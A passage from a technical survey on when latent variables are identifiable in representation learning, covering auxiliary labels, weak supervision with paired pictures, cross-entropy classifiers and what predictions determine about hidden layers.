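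If the variation between seeds were a failure of optimisation rather than identifiability, the better solutions should have had lower losses, but the losses did not reliably identify them. The size of the problem is harder to judge because researchers disagree on how to measure disentanglement. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports systematic differences between the measures. In the original study, five of the six measures were correlated, and the strength of the correlation varied between datasets.

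### Labels as context

A label can help to identify the latent variables without measuring any of them. Suppose the pictures of shapes come from several collections, and each picture is labelled with its collection. The shapes vary more in width in some collections and more in position in others. The generator is the same for every collection, because a shape of a given width and position looks the same in all of them.

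Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that such a label can be enough. They built on work by Hyvärinen and others, who had introduced recorded *auxiliary variables* into nonlinear independent component analysis and learned the latent variables by training classifiers. The auxiliary variable $u$ can be a class label, a time, or almost anything else that somebody recorded alongside the picture. In the model of Khemakhem and colleagues, $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ never sends two latent vectors to the same picture, and the $n$ latent variables are independent given $u$:

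$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

This is an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. The functions $T_{ij}$ are fixed, and the label affects the distribution only through the numbers $\lambda_{ij}(u)$. For a Gaussian variable whose mean and variance both depend on the label, $k = 2$ and the functions are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$.

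Variation across labels breaks the symmetry because a rotation that preserves independence in one collection can destroy it in another. Suppose that width and position are independent Gaussians with variance 1 in the first collection. The cloud is round, so coordinates rotated by 45 degrees are still independent. In the second collection, width has variance 4 and position still has variance 1, so the same rotated coordinates have a correlation of 0.6, which violates the model's independence assumption. The generator must use the same coordinates for both collections, so this rotation is ruled out. If both variances had doubled in the second collection, the cloud would have stayed round and the label would not have ruled out the rotation.

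The proof extends this idea to nonlinear mixtures. Khemakhem and colleagues first show that two models with the same noisy distribution must also have the same noise-free one. For noise-free pictures,

$$\log p(x \mid u) = a(x) - \sum_i \log Z_i(u) + \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u), \qquad z = f^{-1}(x).$$

The term $a(x)$ is hard to handle because it contains the functions $Q_i$ and the amount by which the nonlinear generator $f$ stretches or squeezes space near $x$. But it does not depend on $u$, so subtracting the equation for one label value $u_0$ from the equations for the others removes it. With $nk$ label values besides $u_0$, this leaves $nk$ linear equations for the $nk$ quantities $T_{ij}(z_i)$.

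The equations have a unique solution if the differences $\lambda(u_l) - \lambda(u_0)$ are linearly independent. A rival model with latent variables $\tilde z$ and functions $\tilde T$ that fits equally well satisfies equations of the same form, so

$$T(z) = A\,\tilde T(\tilde z) + c$$

for some invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $c$. The theorem therefore needs $nk + 1$ distinct label values. For width and position with changing means and variances, that means five collections. Ten such variables need 21.

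The matrix $A$ may still mix the variables. If $k$ is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, each learned coordinate depends on exactly one true variable, though the order of the variables and a separate nonlinear rescaling of each remain unknown. The same is true for $k = 1$ if the functions $T_i$ both rise and fall, as $z_i^2$ does. The important exception is Gaussian variables whose means move while their variances stay fixed. A round Gaussian cloud stays round when it moves, so rotating the latent variables and their means together changes nothing observable. A label that shifts only the means can therefore leave the same freedom as the linear model has without a label.

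In simulations, Khemakhem and colleagues generated five latent variables in 40 segments of 1,000 observations each and mixed them with a neural network. Once each coordinate learned by their method was matched to a true variable, the average correlation between them was above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement did much worse. The data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, so the experiment shows that training can find the solution but doesn't test whether real pictures have the required structure. The published paper also claimed that the theorem covered discrete observations, but the researchers later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments suggest that a similar result may still hold.

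### Fewer collections, fewer variables

Twenty-one collections with suitably varied distributions may be hard to find. Later work needs fewer because it tries to identify less. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) assumes that only $n_s$ of the $n$ latent variables change between collections. Its theorem does not need an exponential family, and it requires $2n_s + 1$ collections, where earlier results of this kind often needed $2n + 1$. If only two of ten variables change, five collections are enough. The changing variables are then identifiable individually, up to order and rescaling. The others are identifiable only as a group, separate from the changing variables but possibly mixed with one another.

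Kong and colleagues wanted to train a classifier on labelled collections that would also work on an unlabelled one. Letting too many variables change between collections does harm here. If each collection shows handwritten digits at a different angle, a model with too much freedom might match the 1s in one collection to the 9s in another.

An investigator can also create the variation by selecting pictures. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, define a simple concept as a direction $a$ in the space of latent variables, so that the value of the concept in a picture is the number $\langle a, z\rangle$. For instance, the direction might stand for redness. The investigator starts with a large set of pictures and makes a second set by keeping mainly those with a redness near some value $b$. If $p$ is the density of the original latent variables and $q$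 describes the imprecision of the selection, the selected pictures have density

$$p_C(z) \propto q(b - \langle a, z\rangle)\,p(z).$$

Dividing by $p(z)$ leaves a function of redness alone. As with the pivot, subtracting one log-density from another removes the part that nobody knows how to model, so $p$ can be almost any distribution, including one in which the latent variables are dependent. Rajendran and colleagues prove that under mild conditions $n + 2$ such sets of pictures are enough for $n$ simple concepts, even if the representation has thousands of dimensions. The data then determine the concepts' values, except for the order of the concepts and the scale and zero point of each. They determine nothing about directions outside the span of the chosen concepts, because no pictures were selected along those directions.

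*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* assumes neither linear concepts nor a particular family of distributions. In its example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "ocean" and "shell". Under some conditions on how varied the data are, if a learned model fits the pictures of both classes and uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true model does, its coordinates for the concepts that only sharks have will not depend on "ocean" or "shell". These two classes alone do not separate "predator" from "sleek body", since sharks have both and turtles have neither. Separating them requires other classes that have one concept but not the other. If the classes are diverse enough, every concept that depends on class is identifiable up to order and rescaling.

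All these methods use labels to describe where a picture came from or how someone chose it. An engineer who mainly wants to control object size might prefer to measure the object in every picture and train the generator to match the measurements.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed this kind of training and split disentanglement into two properties. Suppose a generator has dials for size, shape and colour. The size dial is *consistent* if the object's size stays the same whenever that dial is fixed, even if the other dials move. It is *restricted* to size if turning it changes only the object's size.

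The formal definitions use an ideal measuring instrument, $e^*$, which reads the true factors from any picture. Write $z_I$ for the dials under study, $z_R$ for the rest, and $g$ for the learned generator. To test consistency, draw $z_I$ once and then draw the rest twice, independently, from their distribution given $z_I$. The dials are consistent if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e^*_I(g(z_I, z_R)) - e^*_I(g(z_I, z_R')) \big\rVert^2 = 0.$$

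To test restrictiveness, draw $z_R$ once and $z_I$ twice, and measure the other factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e^*_R(g(z_I, z_R)) - e^*_R(g(z_I', z_R)) \big\rVert^2 = 0.$$

A dial with both properties disentangles its factor. Comparing the two formulas shows that size is consistent exactly when the remaining dials, as a group, are restricted to the remaining factors. Neither property of a single dial implies the other. In one model released by Locatello and colleagues, Shu and colleagues found a dial that always fixed the object's colour but also changed its type. In another, they found a dial that changed only the colour, but the resulting colour depended on the other dials.

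Shu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that labels guarantee consistency if every factor can be read from the picture and training succeeds in giving generated pictures and their size-dial settings the same joint distribution as real pictures and their size labels. On real pictures, the ideal instrument for reading size always agrees with the label, so the expected squared difference between them is zero. Because the joint distributions match, the expected squared difference between the instrument's reading and the dial setting is also zero for generated pictures. The size in a generated picture therefore equals the setting of the size dial, regardless of how the other dials are set.

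Theorem 2 states that the same labels do not guarantee restrictiveness. To see why, suppose that objects are between 1 and 3 centimetres wide, and that their hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60 and green at 120. All hues are equally common at every size. Size has a label and hue does not. If $G(s, h)$ is the true generator, consider a rival that adds an offset to the hue dial:

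$$G'(z_1, z_2) = G(z_1,\; z_2 + 60\,z_1),$$

with $z_1$ in centimetres and $z_2$ in degrees. At any given size the offset only turns the colour wheel, and a uniform distribution of hues is still uniform after a turn. The rival therefore produces the same pictures with the same size labels, equally often. No quantity of labelled pictures can tell the two generators apart.

Yet their size dials behave differently. When the rival's hue dial is fixed at 300 degrees, the object is red with the size dial at 1 centimetre, yellow at 2 and green at 3. The size dial is consistent, because the object's size always matches the setting, but it is not restricted to size, because turning it also changes the colour.

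An encoder that inverts the rival generator recovers size correctly from every picture, so someone who only wants to measure size can rely on it. Its second coordinate is the hue minus the offset. This coordinate is 300 degrees for a red object 1 centimetre wide and 180 degrees for a red object 3 centimetres wide. Someone who mistook it for hue would conclude that the two objects had different colours.

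The example works only if hue is circular, but hue doesn't have to be uniformly distributed. If some hues are more common than others, the rival can shift the hue's percentile instead of its angle. Suppose instead that the only unlabelled factor is a position along a line, which the model makes independent of size. A continuous generator can match the distribution of positions at a given size in only two ways, one increasing and one decreasing, and it can't switch between them as size varies smoothly. The labels on size then do make the size dial restricted, much as labels on four of five independent linear factors identify the fifth.

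Small changes to this set-up bring the problem back. If the labelled factor is a category, such as square or disc, the learned position can increase to the right for squares and to the left for discs. Turning the shape dial then also moves the shape across the picture. If the model lets position depend on size, an offset is possible again, as with the linear shear. Two unlabelled factors allow a rotation, which Shu and colleagues use to prove the theorem. In their counterexample, the labelled factor is an angle, the other two are the coordinates of a point distributed uniformly over a disc, and the alternative generator rotates the disc by the labelled angle.

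### What the trained networks did

To test the theory, Shu and colleagues trained *generative adversarial networks*, in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The main experiments used Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes that vary in six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and type, and the viewing angle. Each network received information about one factor or, in some cases, two overlapping groups of factors. The experiments included 864 networks, with 192 for each of four kinds of supervision (one of which was labels) and 96 for combinations of groups.

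Since the true generator was available, Shu and colleagues could measure both properties directly. They trained an encoder to invert each learned generator and scored both properties from 0 to 1. A consistency score of 1 for size means that the encoder's reading of size does not change when other factors change. The supervised property generally scored highest for the factor that had received the supervision, as the theory predicts. One of the six combinations was an exception, which they traced to a setting with which the network had failed to match the data distribution.

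Across the 864 networks, the two properties were strongly correlated. Networks whose dial was consistent for a factor also tended to have a dial restricted to it. Shu and colleagues had expected little correlation, because each network was supervised for only one of the properties and neither implies the other.

Shu and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, by elimination. The supervision allows generators like the hue-shifting rival, so it cannot have excluded them. That leaves the architecture and the training procedure, which for some reason tend to produce generators without such offsets. Some of the correlation may arise because a network that fits its data badly can do badly on both scores, but this would not explain how the better networks acquired a property that nothing in their data required. Shu and colleagues leave the reason for the bias as an open question, but they suspect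 that the bias led earlier researchers to believe that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it.

The bias was often good enough on Shapes3D, but whether it helps depends on what the user means by the unlabelled factor. Suppose the objects are fruit whose hue turns through 60 degrees for every centimetre of growth, starting from an angle that depends on the variety. A painter might take the factors to be size and hue, while a grower takes them to be size and variety, so that making a fruit larger changes its colour. Both can have the same pictures and the same size labels. A network biased towards keeping hue steady gives the painter the right size control, but when the grower uses it to make a fruit larger, it also changes the variety.

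Shu and colleagues count a form of supervision as sufficient only if some learning procedure that uses it succeeds for every true generator in the allowed class. A procedure that favours some generators will fail when the true generator is one of the others.

### Pairs of pictures

Pairs of pictures can show whether the factor is the painter's hue or the grower's variety. The painter collects pairs of objects with the same hue and different sizes, and the grower photographs the same variety at two stages of growth. Neither has to measure hue or variety. Recognising that two pictures share a property is often easier than giving the property a value. For example, Shu and colleagues note that it is easier to find people wearing the same glasses than to come up with a good set of labels for styles of glasses.

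In training, the network generates pairs of pictures the way the real pairs arose, with the same setting of the shared dials and fresh settings of the others, and it must match the distribution of real pairs. The rival generator now fails on the painter's pairs. If it holds the hue dial at 300 degrees and draws sizes of 1 and 3 centimetres, it produces a red object and a green one, but the objects in every real pair have the same hue.

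A third option is to record which of two pictures has the larger value of a factor. This works only for a factor whose values can be ordered, such as size. The table lists what each kind of information guarantees about the size dial if training matches the distribution perfectly.

| Information about size | Consistent | Restricted to size |
|---|---|---|
| Size labels | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Pairs with the same size | Yes | Not guaranteed |
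| Pairs ranked by size | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Pairs that differ only in size | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Any of the first three, plus pairs that differ only in size | Yes | Yes |

When both properties hold, size depends only on the size dial and the other factors depend only on the other dials. The size dial reads in centimetres if the engineer used labels, but its scale is arbitrary if the engineer used only pairs. The other factors, such as hue and position, may still be mixed with one another.

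Shu and colleagues give rules for combining different kinds of pairs. Pairs that differ only in size may be rare, but one collection might have pairs that differ in size and hue, and another pairs that differ in size and position. Training on both guarantees a size dial restricted to size, the one factor the two groups share. Consistency combines similarly, but only under a condition. Pairs that share size and hue, together with pairs that share size and position, guarantee a consistent size dial if, at any given size, every allowed combination of hue and position can be reached from every other by changing one of them at a time. If every reddish object is on the left and every bluish object is on the right, with nothing in between, no such path connects the two clusters. The same setting of the size dial could then produce different sizes in each.

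Another rule is that if each dial is consistent with its own factor, each is also restricted to it. For example, if all the dials except size are individually consistent, they are consistent as a group, which is equivalent to the size dial being restricted to size. Pairs that share one factor at a time are therefore enough to disentangle every factor, as long as there are such pairs for each. Some factors, such as a random scrap of painting used as a background, are impractical to pair or label. Supervising all the other factors still separates them from one another, but turning one of their dials may also change the background.

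In their last set of experiments, Shu and colleagues gave networks pairs or rankings for every factor in five collections of pictures. These networks had consistently higher mutual information gaps than networks trained on pictures alone, and on some measures they did better than networks trained with the true value of every factor. Matching six kinds of pairs at once was difficult on Shapes3D, and some training settings failed, but an engineer can detect such failures without labels by estimating consistency and restrictiveness. To estimate consistency, the engineer encodes pairs that share a factor and checks whether the matching coordinate agrees. Restrictiveness is estimated from pairs that differ in only one factor. Averages of these scores correlated with the measures that require the true factors. Pairs can therefore also help an engineer choose among finished networks, which Locatello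 and colleagues had found no reliable way to do from pictures alone.

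## Classifiers trained on class labels

Measuring factors or pairing pictures takes effort, and most labelled datasets give only the class of each input. Engineers use these datasets to train classifiers, without a generator. A classifier only has to predict the class, but researchers often find that a weighted sum of its activations gives other properties of the input, such as an object's position. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the data are generated, every classifier that predicts the labels as well as possible also represents all the latent variables, up to a linear map.

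### Clusters on a sphere

In their model, each picture comes from a latent vector $z$ with $d$ coordinates and length 1, so $z$ is a point on the surface of a sphere. Each class $c$ has a centre $v_c$ on the same sphere, and its members scatter around the centre with density

$$p(z \mid c) \propto e^{\kappa \langle v_c, z\rangle}.$$

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a round Gaussian restricted to the sphere. A larger $\kappa$ makes the clusters tighter. All classes are equally common. The generator $g$ is continuous and maps different latent vectors to different pictures.

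The learner sees only pictures and class names. Its encoder $f$ turns a picture into $d$ numbers, and a linear prediction head gives class $c$ the probability

$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta\langle w_c, f(x)\rangle}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\langle w_{c'}, f(x)\rangle}}.$$

Training minimises the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of $-\log q$ for the correct class. Most classifiers use this loss.

The theorem also requires the differences between the class centres to span all $d$ dimensions, which takes at least $d+1$ classes. If $d = 3$ and the classes are cities on a globe, there must be four cities that do not all lie on one circle.

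### Why the optimum is linear

The expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones for almost every picture. Since the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probabilities as

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa\langle v_c, z\rangle}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\kappa\langle v_{c'}, z\rangle}}.$$

This has the same form as the network's prediction. Write $h(z) = f(g(z))$ for the representation of the picture that $z$ generates. Dividing the probability of class $a$ by that of class $b$ cancels the sums, and taking logarithms leaves

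$$\beta\langle w_a - w_b,\; h(z)\rangle = \kappa\langle v_a - v_b,\; z\rangle.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $z$. Now fix $b$ and choose $d$ other classes for which the differences $v_a - v_b$ are linearly independent. Stack these differences as the rows of a matrix $V$, and the matching differences $w_a - w_b$ as the rows of $W$. The $d$ equations become $\beta W h(z) = \kappa V z$. As $z$ moves over the sphere, $Vz$ takes values in all $d$ directions, so $W$ must be invertible. Therefore

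$$h(z) = \frac{\kappa}{\beta}\, W^{-1} V z.$$

However nonlinear the generator is, the encoder has undone it up to the matrix $\tfrac{\kappa}{\beta}W^{-1}V$.

The information comes from the probabilities of the wrong classes. If a network only had to rank the right class first, it could represent the pictures in many ways. To minimize the loss, it must also correctly estimate how much more likely "dog" is than "lorry" for a particular picture of a cat. On the globe, each such comparison shows how much closer a point is to one city than to another, and enough comparisons locate the point.

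Auxiliary-variable theory, in which a label records where a picture came from, uses the same subtraction between label values. It also explains why the matrix stays unknown. Each latent variable here enters the density through a single linear term, and the theory cannot rule out mixing in that case.

Reizinger and colleagues first prove their result for training in which each picture and its altered copies form a separate class. They conclude that almost any classification task is enough to recover the latent variables, but the labels must still follow clusters whose centres differ in every latent direction. If brightness has the same distribution in every class, the centres do not differ in brightness and the theorem does not apply.

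### Simulated data

In simulations, Reizinger and colleagues drew latent vectors from such clusters, passed them through an invertible neural network and trained classifiers on the output. They then fitted a linear map from each classifier's representation to the true latent vectors and measured $R^2$, the percentage of variance that the map explains, on fresh data.

| Latent dimensions | Classes | Distribution within a class | $R^2$ |
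|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 10$ | 99.8 |
| 10 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 10$ | 97.2 |
| 20 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 10$ | 82.1 |
| 5 | 10 | von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 10$ | 97.5 |
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, $\kappa = 50$ | 65.5 |
| 5 | 100 | Gaussian | 99.6 |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4 |

The theorem covers the first five rows, so the low scores for 20 dimensions and for tight clusters arise because training uses finite samples and stops short of the exact minimum, not because identifiability fails. For a picture at the centre of its own class, the odds against another class whose centre is at a right angle to it are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, when $\kappa = 10$, and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ to 1 when $\kappa = 50$. A network that gets the second figure wrong by a factor of a thousand has practically the same loss as one that gets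 it right, although the proof requires such ratios to be exact. Larger training batches improved recovery from tight clusters. The difficulty with tight clusters is a concern for real classifiers, because engineers usually want classes that are easy to tell apart.

Recovery was very poor in related runs with ten classes and 10 or 20 latent dimensions, where the theorem's condition fails. A Gaussian distribution violates the assumptions but does no harm, because the log ratio of two equally wide Gaussians, unlike that of two Laplace distributions, is still linear in $z$.

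### Pictures of toys and shapes

Reizinger and colleagues then trained networks on several collections of pictures to name the object in each picture, and used linear readouts to predict other factors from the hidden layer. For comparison, they predicted the same factors directly from the pixels. The table gives correlations between predicted and true values for a simple three-layer network and for a convolutional network, an architecture designed for images.

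| Collection and factor | Raw pixels | Simple network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, scale | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3D, viewing angle | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| MPI3D photographs, vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| smallNORB, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

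These factors are much easier to read from the trained networks than from the pixels, with a few exceptions such as position in dSprites. But the theorem doesn't explain why. dSprites consists of white squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in scale, orientation and position. Three classes are enough for at most two latent dimensions, and the pictures have more. Each shape also appears at every combination of scale, orientation and position, so a picture's position gives no information about its label. Finally, the shapes are easy to tell apart. When the correct class has probability 1, the cross-entropy has no minimum, because scaling up the weights always lowers it further.

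Position is easy to read from the pixels themselves, before any training on labels. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number and adding up the results gives the shape's horizontal position times its area, so among shapes of equal area, position is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels. Viewing angle in Shapes3D is not such a sum, and the network does make it easier to read. It is unclear whether this comes from training on labels, because an untrained network also transforms the pixels nonlinearly, and Reizinger and colleagues report no untrained baseline for these datasets.

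Reizinger and colleagues report results for ImageNet-X, a set of ordinary photographs in which people marked properties such as unusual brightness or pose. Linear classifiers applied to two networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes predicted most of these properties significantly better than chance. Some properties, including "darker" and "brighter", could also be predicted from untrained networks or from the pixels. The significance tests compared each result with chance, which is a low standard when an untrained network can also beat it. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the marked properties are only stand-ins for the true latent variables.

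### What the predictions leave out

A more general theorem separates what the labels determine from what they leave free. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume only that the log odds between any two classes are a linear function of the latent variables:

$$p(y \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^* z).$$

The softmax function exponentiates the scores in $W^*z$, one for each class, and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The latent variables need not lie on a sphere, and the labels may be causes or effects of the latent variables. Let $n'$ be the number of independent directions in which the latent variables affect the class probabilities, which is the rank of $W^*$ after subtracting its average row from every row. The representation has $m$ coordinates, and the head multiplies it by a matrix $U$.

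Theorem 4.1 states that if $m \ge n'$, every network with the lowest possible loss satisfies

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*, \qquad U\nu(z) = 0,$$

where $A$ has rank $n'$. We can call $Az$ the visible part of the representation, because the predictions depend on it. The ignored part is $\nu(z)$, which disappears when the head multiplies it by $U$. It may be a faithful copy of some latent variables, a complicated function of them, or zero.

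Adding the same number to every class's score does not change the probabilities. With $C$ classes, the probabilities therefore depend on only $C-1$ independent differences between scores, so $n'$ is at most $C-1$.

Suppose, for example, that photographs show cats, dogs and rabbits. They vary in body size $s$, ear length $e$, fur length $r$, brightness $b$ and position $p$, each measured from its average. Let the true log odds be

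$$\log\frac{P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{cat})} = s - r, \qquad \log\frac{P(\text{rabbit})}{P(\text{cat})} = e - s.$$

These two log odds determine all three probabilities. An optimal network must represent both, up to an invertible linear map, but needn't represent anything else. Brightness and position don't affect the labels, so the labels don't constrain them. Size does affect the labels, but it isn't identifiable either, because increasing size, ear length and fur length by one unit each leaves both log odds unchanged. If a linear readout recovers size from the hidden layer, it must get some of its information from the ignored part of that layer, and size could be missing from another classifier with the same loss.

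The same reasoning shows that labels cannot account for the dSprites results. The representation has 512 coordinates, but three classes make at most two directions visible. If quantities are uncorrelated, linear readouts from two directions can explain shares of their variance that add up to at most 2. The convolutional network's correlations with horizontal position, vertical position and scale were 0.99, 0.99 and 0.92. Squaring them gives shares of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.85, which add up to about 2.8. The readouts must therefore have used directions that have no effect on the predictions. The architecture and training procedure preserved that information, though predicting the labels did not require it.

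ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow up to 999 visible directions, so the labels might explain the ImageNet-X results. One of the two networks has 2,048 coordinates, which leaves at least 1,049 directions that don't affect its predictions. Researchers could test this explanation by removing those directions and repeating the readouts on the rest.

### Too few neurons

The theorem requires at least as many coordinates as there are directions that affect the class probabilities. Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer coordinates, the best encoder is generically nonlinear, meaning that it is linear only in special cases.

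To see why, suppose that two latent variables affect the labels but the representation has one coordinate, equal to $z_1 + z_2$. Every picture with $z_2 = -z_1$ then has the representation 0, so the head gives all classes the same probability, although the true probabilities vary among these pictures. A nonlinear encoder can lower the loss by changing the representations of some of them. No such change would help only if the head gave all classes the same probability for every picture, and other linear encoders can achieve a lower loss than that.

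In their test, eight latent variables determined the probabilities of 64 classes. With two, four or six coordinates, a nonlinear encoder reached a lower loss than a linear one. With eight or ten, both matched the true probabilities almost perfectly. The encoders received the latent variables themselves, so the test confirms which kind of function is best but doesn't show whether training on pictures would find it.

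### From mixtures to individual variables

Even when all the latent variables are visible, a single neuron may respond to a mixture of them. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which the individual variables can be recovered.

In the first, the latent variables are never negative, and each has an exponential distribution within each class. The representation has exactly as many neurons as latent variables, and its activations are never negative either. The network also has the lowest possible energy, defined as the average squared activation. The theorem fixes the total variance of the activations within classes so that the network can't reduce its energy by shrinking all the activations.

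Suppose a neuron computes $a z_1 + b z_2$. Neither weight can be negative, since otherwise some pictures would produce a negative activation. The neuron's energy is

$$a^2\,\mathbb{E}[z_1^2] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}[z_2^2] + 2ab\,\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_2].$$

For exponential variables, the first two terms summed over all neurons depend only on the fixed variance. The last term adds to the energy unless $a$ or $b$ is zero. At minimum energy, each neuron therefore responds to exactly one latent variable, and only the order and scale of the variables remain unknown.

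In simulations with five latent variables, training often found this solution slowly or not at all. Zhou and Klindt matched each neuron to a different latent variable and averaged the correlations. Only three of ten networks reached an average of 0.90 within a million training steps. All ten did with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and their median was 0.99. With weight decay, even networks whose activations could be negative averaged 0.97. The sign of the latent variables mattered more than the sign of the activations. Reversing the sign of each latent value with 10 per cent probability lowered the average to 0.77, and raising the probability to 50 per cent lowered it to 0.05.

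The second set of conditions requires the latent variables to be *sparse*, meaning that only a few are nonzero in any one picture. This can make more latent variables recoverable than there are visible directions. In the example of cats, dogs and rabbits, suppose that no animal is unusual in more than one of size, ear length and fur length. The two log odds, $s-r$ and $e-s$, are then $(t, -t)$ for an animal whose size differs from average by $t$, $(0, t)$ if its ear length does, and $(-t, 0)$ if its fur length does. These patterns lie along three different lines, so the two log odds determine which trait is unusual and by how much, though brightness and position remain invisible.

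In general, suppose that at most $k$ latent variables are non-zero in any picture. Zhou and Klindt prove that the visible part determines all the latent variables if changing at most $2k$ of them always changes at least one log odds. This is because two different latent vectors with at most $k$ non-zero entries each differ in at most $2k$ places, so they must give different log odds.

They tested this with 16 latent variables and eight visible directions. Sparse regression recovered the latent variables almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear readout explained only about half of their variance, as expected with half as many directions as variables. But the theorem assumes that we know the matrix $A$, which we don't when we study a trained network. A method that also had to learn the matrix from representations alone reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one latent variable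 was non-zero at a time, and did markedly worse with two or three. Sparse autoencoders also have to learn the matrix. Zhou and Klindt suggest that sparsity explains their success, although the autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues tested generally failed to confine a concept to one feature.

Nobody knows the true latent variables behind real photographs, so Zhou and Klindt looked for indirect evidence in four vision networks. In all twelve comparisons, neurons with more interpretable responses tended to have closer counterparts in the other networks. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were weak (0.16 and 0.14) and not statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would show only that networks agree with one another.

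### Several labels for each picture

Asking more questions about each picture can also make more directions visible. If the log odds of a yes-or-no answer are linear in the latent variables, each question adds at most one visible direction. For the photographs of animals, five suitable questions would make all five latent variables visible.

*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) shows that labels from several tasks can make independent latent variables identifiable. It assumes that the latent variables are not Gaussian and that they determine the answers to the tasks, which may be yes-or-no questions or numerical measurements. If there are as many tasks as latent variables, and none is redundant, ordinary training recovers a linear mixture of the latent variables. Linear independent component analysis can then separate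 them, up to order and scale. The labels are needed because independence alone cannot separate the variables when the mixture is nonlinear.

Ahuja and colleagues also prove that one task can be enough, but under much stronger assumptions. Once scaled by their effects on the label, the latent variables must all have the same distribution. The logarithm of that distribution's density must be a polynomial whose degree grows at least in proportion to the number of latent variables. The theorem also restricts which encoders the learner may consider.

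Ahuja and colleagues ran simulations with 16, 24 or 50 latent variables, and with as many tasks as latent variables, three quarters as many, or half as many. For numerical labels with 16 and 50 latent variables, adding independent component analysis clearly improved the match between coordinates and latent variables, even with half as many tasks. For yes-or-no labels the gains were smaller, and there were none with 50 latent variables, or with 24 latent variables and 12 tasks. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to classifiers that had not learned the best possible predictions. With 16 latent variables and eight tasks, the labels fix only eight mixtures, so a linear method can recover more than eight variables only by using information that the network happened to keep.

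Independent component analysis may fail if the latent variables are correlated or Gaussian. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle et al., 2023) instead assumes that each task depends on only a few of the latent variables. Suppose one task depends only on a shape's width $s$ and another only on its position $p$. The head for each task needs one non-zero weight if the coordinates are $s$ and $p$, but two if they are the mixtures $s+p$ and $s-p$. The predictions are the same either way, but training that favors heads with few non-zero weights will select the unmixed coordinates, even if width and position are correlated.

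This preference for sparse heads helps only if the tasks separate the variables. A shape with position $p$ and width $s$ has its right edge at $p + s/2$ and its left edge at $p - s/2$. If one task is to report the right edge and the other the left, the sparsest heads use the two edges as coordinates instead of width and position.

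## One classifier, many possible hidden layers

The theorems about class labels describe what all the best classifiers have in common. We can also take a single classifier, hold its predictions fixed, and ask how much its hidden layer could vary. We write the classifier as $f = c \circ h$, with encoder $h$ and head $c$. Many pairs $(h, c)$ can produce the same $f$.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives an exact test for which properties of a representation the predictions determine. Once we choose a class of allowed encoder–head pairs, a property is identifiable from the predictor exactly when it has the same value for all allowed pairs that produce the same predictor.

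To prove this, first suppose that all the pairs producing $f$ agree on whether the representation has the property. Then $f$ determines the answer. Now suppose instead that $(h, c)$ and $(\tilde h, \tilde c)$ both produce $f$, but $h$ has the property and $\tilde h$ lacks it. Any rule that uses only $f$ gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

This is Koopmans and Reiersol's definition of identifiability with the predictor in place of the distribution of observed data. Someone who knows only the loss knows even less, because different predictors can have the same loss.

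Some properties pass the test. If $f$ gives two pictures different predictions, then every possible hidden layer $h$ must give them different representations. Predictions can therefore prove that the hidden layer keeps a distinction, but generally not that it has discarded one.

### A coordinate that the head ignores

Suppose a classifier decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Let $q(x)$ be any other quantity, such as whether the person wears glasses. Append it to the representation, and let the new head use only the old coordinates:

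$$h^q(x) = (h(x),\, q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

Then $c^q(h^q(x)) = c(h(x))$ for every picture, so the two systems make identical predictions, even on pictures outside the training set. The unread coordinate in networks A, B and C was an example of this, as is the ignored part $\nu(z)$ in Zhou and Klindt's theorem. We can choose $q$ to change most of the properties that people attribute to representations.

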